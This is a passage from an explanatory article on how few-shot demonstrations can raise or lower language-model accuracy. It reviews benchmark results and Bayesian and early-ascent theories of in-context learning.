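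Prompts with several examples can also lower accuracy on some reasoning tasks. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning under altered versions of real-world rules. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with few-shot prompts, depending on the rules. Nearly all the other models also lost accuracy, but Qwen2.5 72B stayed close to perfect.

The length of the worked solutions may be part of the problem. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in tests of several base models, longer solutions in the demonstrations generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. For harder problems, the developers switched to zero-shot prompts because they found that demonstrations could limit how long a model reasoned. Some base models handled zero-shot prompts well, but GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did substantially worse.

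### Tasks where examples supply missing information

Examples can help a reasoning model when the instruction leaves something out. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) asked models to sort about 550 Amazon reviews into five classes, from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". The full DeepSeek-R1 model scored 76.8% with no examples, 81.1% with five and 91.3% with 30. Its score was higher than zero-shot at all six example counts tested, from five to 50, which contradicts the claim that few-shot prompting consistently worsens its performance.

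The instruction already listed the five labels and the output format, so the gain probably came from what the examples showed about the task itself. Labelled reviews can show a model where a particular group of annotators drew the line between "Positive" and "Strongly Positive", which it can't work out through general reasoning. The peak at 30 examples is less certain, since accuracy fell to 82.6% with 50 but Huang and Wang tried only one selection of examples at each length.

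These results provide little evidence about the effect of a single example. With five examples, one for each label, four of the seven models scored 0.7 to 3.5 points lower than with none. With 50 examples, all seven scored higher than with none.

Images can supply information that is hard to put into words. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about microscope images and other measurements of materials. The researchers had GPT-4o generate questions from figures in scientific papers and kept 994 after filtering and expert review. They made the other 506 from three collections of labelled images. For each test question, they drew examples at random from the same source. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the 506 questions from labelled collections.

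| Model | No examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.2 | 69.0 | 70.6 | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.7 | 71.5 | 69.8 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.6 | 42.7 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 55.9 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.7 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 32.4 | 34.6 |

GPT-4o's rise of 21 points is unlikely to come from learning the answer format. The questions from scientific papers also required a single-letter answer, and its score on those rose only from 62.6% to 65.2% with 16 examples. Most of the 21-point improvement came from one task, choosing among three names for the structure of a titanium alloy. Two examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on that task from 60% to 88%. A model that has seen few such images may not know what a named structure looks like, and an example shows it. Some examples may also have closely resembled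 the test image, because they came from the same collection.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B did worse with examples than without them on both groups of questions, regardless of how many it was given. Two older models, LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, scored zero with eight or 16 examples because they stopped giving a valid option, so their scores reflect a failure to follow the answer format rather than a loss of knowledge.

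Lai and colleagues did not test one-shot prompts, and their effect is hard to infer from the other results. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two examples lowered the score by 8 points, while four raised it by 25. On the titanium task, the model's accuracy with two examples was 27%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

### One demonstration in recent image models

Few studies appear to have measured the effect of exactly one demonstration on the leading models of 2026. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, measured it on image classification with smaller models. In one task, which involved sorting photographs into four categories, Qwen2-VL-2B was right 94% of the time with no demonstration and 43% of the time with one correctly labelled demonstration. Each run used only about 25 test images, but a 51-point drop is far too large to be noise.

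All of this model's answers were valid labels, so formatting errors did not cause the loss. With one demonstration, 83% of its answers matched the demonstration's label, a much stronger effect than most label effects in small text models. The formula for repeated labels from the GPT-3 experiments fits well. Some answers would match even without repetition, since a quarter of the images belong to each category. If the model repeats the label on a share r of the questions, then r + (1 − r)/4 = 0.83, so r is about 77%. The predicted accuracy is 0.23 × 94% + 0.77 × 25%, or about 41%, close to the 43% Rostami measured.

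Demonstrations hurt larger models from the same developer less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96% both without demonstrations and with eight. Demonstrations could also help when the answer format was unfamiliar. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 16 demonstrations raised Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 18% to 29%, a gain Rostami attributes to the model learning the format.

Rostami also tested four commercial models, once each on the photographs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Amazon Nova models were stable, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 88% with no demonstrations to 12% with four. Guessing would score 25%, so the grader may have missed some correct answers. Rostami notes that these models tend to answer at length, and used a stricter one-word instruction only in a separate test with made-up labels. However, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% when naming simple shapes, so a general problem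 with the answer format would not explain the fall.

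## Theories of why one example can lower accuracy

In the image experiments, one correctly labelled photograph more than halved a model's accuracy. Several theories treat the prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model should continue. The training data included many kinds of text, such as translations, quizzes and biographies, and the model predicts well only if it can identify which of these a prompt resembles. On these theories, a correct example can lower accuracy by making the prompt resemble the wrong kind of text.

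### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into mathematics. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept, which governs what tends to follow what. In a short biography, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model that has learned such data perfectly predicts by averaging over concepts:

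p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The model multiplies the probability of an output under each concept by the probability of that concept given the prompt, then adds up the results. This is Bayesian inference, in which evidence raises the probability of the hypotheses that fit it best.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" gives the example of a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". The two finished sentences make the biography concept more probable, which in turn makes "Polish" a more probable next word. But after "German", a biography would normally go on to Einstein's occupation, not to Gandhi. Joining separate examples therefore produces text unlike the training documents, which makes the concept harder to infer.

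The main theorem gives a condition under which many examples overcome this problem. Let θ* be the concept behind the examples, θ any other concept, and ℓ the number of tokens in each example. The condition uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, at each token:

KL₁(θ*‖θ) + … + KL_ℓ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

The left side of the condition is the evidence within one example that separates the right concept from a wrong one. The right side accounts for errors caused by the abrupt start of each example and by the divider between examples. If the condition holds for every wrong concept, the error approaches its lowest possible level as the number of examples goes to infinity. Because the theorem describes this limit, it doesn't show whether a single example helps.

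Longer examples should help under this theory, because the left side grows with ℓ. Xie and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 on short LAMBADA passages. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples, 70.7% with five about twice as long, and 69.6% when the short ones were repeated. The difference is small, and they did not run the test with one example.

### An artificial language in which zero-shot won

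Xie and colleagues also built an artificial dataset, GINC, so that they would know every concept in it. Its documents list properties of entities, much as a biography lists facts about a person, and each concept is a different set of probabilities for which property comes next. They trained small language models on these documents and tested them with 0 to 64 examples. In the main experiments, which used five concepts, accuracy rose with the number of examples.

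In another version, with 12 concepts and a vocabulary of 100, the model did worse with a few examples than with none, although accuracy could recover as Xie and colleagues added more. The temperature, which controls how random the documents are, was 0.01 in this version instead of 0.1. They made each concept by mixing 100 random rules, each of which fixes what follows every property. By their formula, the heaviest rule has on average just over half of the total weight at a temperature of 0.01, compared with about a tenth at 0.1. The documents at 0.01 therefore have low entropy (the next property is easy to predict), so a sudden jump from one example to the next looks more out of place.

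Xie and colleagues suggest that this "distracting prompt structure" caused the initial loss. This hypothesis is not part of their theorem, and they did not test it separately, which they could have done by keeping the same examples and changing only the transitions between them, so that each example led into the next as it would in a training document. Predictable training documents also make the test input more informative, so the model may recognise the concept without any examples. That would explain why an example fails to help, but not why it lowers accuracy.

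### A worked case with two tasks

A small calculation shows how the choice of demonstration can decide whether accuracy rises or falls. Suppose a prompt could be a request for translation or a question to answer, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The user wants a translation. The model is right 90% of the time if it settles on translation and 10% of the time if it settles on question answering. Its zero-shot accuracy is

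0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

Now add a demonstration that is four times as probable under translation as under question answering. By Bayes' rule, the odds of translation go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8, and accuracy becomes

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A demonstration that favours question answering by 4 to 1 lowers the probability of translation to 0.2, and accuracy becomes

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

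Both demonstrations may be correct translations. A translated news sentence would probably favour translation, while a translated question might favour question answering.

The same demonstrations have different effects if the zero-shot prompt is clearer or less clear.

| Probability of translation before the demonstration | Zero-shot accuracy | With the helpful demonstration | With the misleading one |
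|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.0% | 34.6% (+16.6) | 12.2% (−5.8) |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 74.0% (+24.0) | 26.0% (−24.0) |
| 0.9 | 82.0% | 87.8% (+5.8) | 65.4% (−16.6) |

When a good instruction has already made the task fairly clear, the harm from the misleading demonstration is nearly three times the benefit from the helpful one. This fits the results on school maths problems, where single examples mostly lowered the scores of models that already did well.

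An average loss over many demonstrations is harder to explain. Suppose the model has learned, correctly, that 80% of translation examples are of the helpful kind and 20% of the misleading kind. The average one-shot accuracy is then 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 26%, or 64.4%, well above zero-shot. More generally, if a Bayesian model's probabilities are accurate, a demonstration drawn from the right task can't lower that task's probability on average. Accuracy in this example would fall on average only if more than half of the demonstrations favoured question answering, rather than the one in five the model had learned. A single demonstration can therefore lower accuracy by chance, but an average loss requires prompts that differ from the training data. In Xie and colleagues' account, they differ at the joins between examples.

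### Re-weighting and shifting

Lin and Lee propose a different mismatch, in which the demonstrations' inputs resemble those of another task. They study sequences of numbers, for which they can calculate the ideal prediction exactly. Each task has a centre μ, around which its inputs x lie, and a slope w, which gives the output y = w·x plus some noise. The tasks form groups, as real training text does, and the tasks in group m have centres near a typical value μₘ and slopes near a typical value wₘ.

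After seeing k demonstrations, the ideal predictor multiplies the new input by the average slope

π̃₁w̃₁ + π̃₂w̃₂ + … + π̃_M w̃_M,

where M is the number of groups, π̃ₘ is the probability of group m given the prompt, and w̃ₘ is that group's slope after adjustment to the demonstrations. A demonstration can therefore change the prediction in two ways. It can change the probabilities of the groups, which Lin and Lee call re-weighting, or move the slopes towards the demonstrated rule, which they call shifting. When re-weighting dominates, the model retrieves a task it already knows. When shifting dominates, it learns a new one. If the groups are tightly clustered, re-weighting happens much sooner.

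One of their examples has two groups. Inputs in group 1 centre on +1 and have a slope of −1, while inputs in group 2 centre on −1 and have a slope of +1. The demonstrations have inputs like group 1 but the slope of group 2. On average, each input adds 2 to the log odds of group 1, and each label subtracts only 1, because labels in the training data are noisy. The test input also adds 2 on average, so the log odds after k demonstrations are about k + 2.

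| Demonstrations | Odds favouring the wrong group | Predicted slope (correct: +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 1 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 20 to 1 | −0.91 |
| 2 | 55 to 1 | −0.96 |

The slopes in the table follow from the average log odds. They ignore shifting because one demonstration closes only about 0.1% of the gap between a group's slope and the correct one. Closing half the gap would take about 800 demonstrations. In Lin and Lee's numerical results, the wrong group kept gaining weight until about 32 demonstrations, and the error fell later as shifting became the dominant effect.

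Even here, some single demonstrations help. The formula implies that a demonstration favours the wrong group only if its input lies between 0 and 4. About 84% of demonstrations meet this condition, and the other 16% favour the right group.

### The early-ascent theorem

Lin and Lee call this pattern early ascent: the error first rises and then falls as the number of demonstrations grows. Their theorem states when it must occur. Let R_k be the average squared error with k demonstrations, and let μ* and w* be the centre and slope of the demonstrated task. Let α be the group that the demonstrations most resemble, meaning the one with the smallest value of

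‖μₘ − μ*‖² / 2σx² + E[(wₘ·x − w*·x)²] / 2σy²,

where σx and σy measure the noise in the training inputs and outputs, and E is the average over the demonstrations' inputs. The first term measures the mismatch in inputs and the second the mismatch in labels. In the example above, the total is 1 for group 1 and 2 for group 2, so α is group 1.

The theorem has two conditions:

1. Using the slope of group α alone would give a larger error than the zero-shot prediction.
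2. The tasks within each group are similar enough, relative to the noise in the data.

If both hold, R_k is greater than R₀ for some k of at least 1, though not necessarily for k = 1. The proof makes the groups ever tighter and then increases k until one group dominates, so it doesn't establish the effect of the first demonstration. R_k is also an average over demonstrations, so one can't use the theorem to identify which ones are harmful.

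The proof also assumes linear regression, demonstrations without label noise, and a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly. Lin and Lee acknowledge that this setting differs from real language. They also observed early ascent in simulations with moderately noisy labels, a non-linear rule, or discrete tokens. But nobody knows the task groups of a real language model, or how tightly they cluster, so we can't check the two conditions for an actual prompt.

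Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 the English question "What is the color of apple?", its Korean translation, and then "What is the color of banana?" The model answered in Korean that bananas are yellow, when it should have translated the second question. This fits the theory, because the inputs were questions and so suggested that the task was question answering. But this single prompt doesn't show that the demonstration lowered accuracy compared with zero-shot prompting. Without the demonstration, the prompt wouldn't have indicated that the task was translation, and the model would presumably have answered the question in English.

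Both papers cite GPT-3's results on LAMBADA as a case of early ascent, but the prompt format also changed in that test. Reynolds and McDonell's French translations in the plain format are a clearer case because the format stayed the same while the scores fell with one demonstration and recovered with ten.

### GPT-4 and altered addition

Lin and Lee's theory also predicts that when demonstrations follow a slightly altered version of a familiar task, a few will help the model retrieve the familiar task, while many will teach it the altered one. They tested this on GPT-4 with two-digit sums in which "(?)" replaced the plus sign and every answer was one too high, such as 73(?)80=154. They scored each of GPT-4's answers against both ordinary addition and the altered rule.

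When answers were scored against ordinary addition, GPT-4's error rate fell from 75.0% with no demonstration to 36.2% with one, then rose to 85.1% with sixteen. The table uses both sets of error rates to show what percentage of the time GPT-4 gave each answer.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| 1 | 63.8 | 1.7 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 66.1 | 4.1 | 29.8 |
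| 4 | 50.7 | 39.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 75.6 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 83.2 | 1.9 |

One demonstration with a wrong sum thus made GPT-4 much more likely to add correctly. Much of this improvement is explained by the zero-shot prompt, which mentioned examples but included none and never said what "(?)" meant. In three of the four zero-shot outputs that Lin and Lee print, GPT-4 asked for more information instead of giving a number. The demonstration suggested that the symbol meant something like addition and showed that the answer should be a number. A zero-shot prompt with an ordinary plus sign would have left far less room for improvement.

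The later switch from ordinary to altered sums is good evidence that retrieval comes before learning, but not evidence of early ascent, which concerns errors on the rule the demonstrations follow. GPT-4's zero-shot error on that rule was already 100%, so no demonstration could have raised it.

*MatheMagic* (2025) tested newer models on altered arithmetic with 0 to 512 examples. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano improved steadily and levelled off at around 32 examples, while Llama 3 8B improved moderately and then dropped sharply after 128. Zero-shot accuracy was about 20%, but only because some questions have the same answer under the normal and altered rules. Without those questions it was at most 0.4%, so here too a first example could hardly have lowered accuracy.

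These results also show a limit of Xie and colleagues' account, in which a model can only select among concepts from its training. Their small models failed on prompts based on concepts that were not in the training data. Rules like "add, then add one" may have appeared in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-5, but shifting more naturally explains how these models came to follow a rule that conflicts with ordinary arithmetic.

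### When the task is already clear

A demonstration can also mislead a model that has correctly identified the task. Qiu and colleagues use nearly the same formula as Xie and colleagues, but their hidden hypothesis covers the task as well as what the inputs are like, which features matter and how to treat irrelevant details.

In an experiment with 32 film reviews, every example and the test question came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis, so the model could hardly have mistaken the task when the edited reviews lowered its accuracy. The experimenters also added irrelevant numbers to the example maths problems, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there were. Performance could still fall substantially, especially in smaller models, even though the solutions and answers in the examples stayed correct.

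The two-task calculation applies here if we replace the two tasks with two ways of reading the same kind of question. This could explain drops in accuracy in instruction-tuned models, which rarely misunderstand a plain request. It also makes the theory harder to test, because there are so many possible hypotheses that a researcher who sees a drop can nearly always find one that would explain it.

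### How demonstrations combine inside a model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, looked for the effect of each demonstration in a model's internal calculations by studying function vectors. A function vector is the combined output of certain attention heads, the units that carry out attention. When researchers add this vector to the model's calculations on a zero-shot prompt, the model tends to perform the task shown in the original demonstrations.

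Wang and colleagues measured the vector from each demonstration separately by blocking attention to the others. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. The heads also attended more to demonstrations that made the task unambiguous. For instance, if the task is to lowercase words, "Tree → tree" is clear, while "tree → tree" could equally mean copying.

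The experiments used 3, 5 and 10 demonstrations, mostly with a model of about 2 billion parameters. If the result extends to one demonstration, the sum has a single term, so there is no clearer demonstration to draw attention away from an ambiguous one. This would fit the translation experiment in which adding a good example undid most of the damage from the worst one.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a related conjecture, that a vector extracted from several demonstrations works like one representative demonstration when inserted into a zero-shot prompt. A randomly chosen demonstration may be far from representative, which would help explain why the effect of a single example varies so much. Neither study directly measured when one demonstration does worse than none.

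### Comparing the theories with results from real models

The Bayesian theories predict that some single examples help and others hurt on the same task, which is also what Schoch and Ji concluded from their tests. Lin and Lee's version also predicts that labels matter little at first, because inputs alone can retrieve a known task, and matter more as demonstrations are added. This fits Krishna Kumar's finding that correct labels helped on average only with more than one demonstration.

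Neither Bayesian theory predicts label bias or explains why examples labelled "entailment" tended to work best for Dikaios and colleagues. A theorist could add a hidden concept for lists whose items all have the same label, but would then have to explain why some models are far more likely than others to repeat the demonstration's label.

The collapse in image models is a more serious problem for early ascent. Rostami defines it as accuracy that falls as demonstrations are added, in the worst cases to below chance. Lin and Lee's theory predicts an eventual recovery, because enough correct demonstrations would teach the right task even to a model that had retrieved the wrong one. The recovery might need more demonstrations than Rostami used, but a model that sorts photographs with 94% accuracy has already identified the task, and correct examples should not make it retrieve a different one.

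The theories can also be too easy to apply after the fact. *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026) used a language model to predict which students would drop out of online courses. Performance dropped slightly with a single example, while three per category raised the F1 score from 0.84 to 0.89 and five raised it to 0.90. The paper attributes the drop to task retrieval, citing Lin and Lee. But retrieval can raise accuracy as well as lower it, so it could have explained a small gain equally well. To test the explanation, the researchers would have to identify the wrongly retrieved task and show that the model's errors match it. Performance fell again with 10 and 20 examples. The paper attributes this second drop to the longer prompt, and early ascent doesn't predict it.

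The theorem behind LMS3, from Liu and colleagues, applies directly to a single example and does not assume hidden tasks, but it covers only cases in which the example helps.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the assumption behind the Bayesian theories. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial. It could predict a new patient's result at once, or first generate results for some imaginary patients and then predict. The imaginary patients add no information, so a Bayesian model's prediction should be the same on average either way:

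p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ⱼ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every j ≥ 1,

where Z₁ to Zₙ are the observed results and z is a possible new one. This is the martingale property. Falck and colleagues tested it on simple artificial data with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It held over short runs of generated data, but in some settings the predictions drifted over longer runs. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

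This result counts most directly against Lin and Lee's idealised model, which always satisfies the martingale property because it ignores the order of the demonstrations. It counts less against Xie and colleagues' theory, in which the joins between examples can make order matter. In their artificial language, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Falck and colleagues did not test whether Bayes' rule approximates the effect of a first demonstration. That would require comparing a model's answers before and after single examples that are known to support each task to a given degree.
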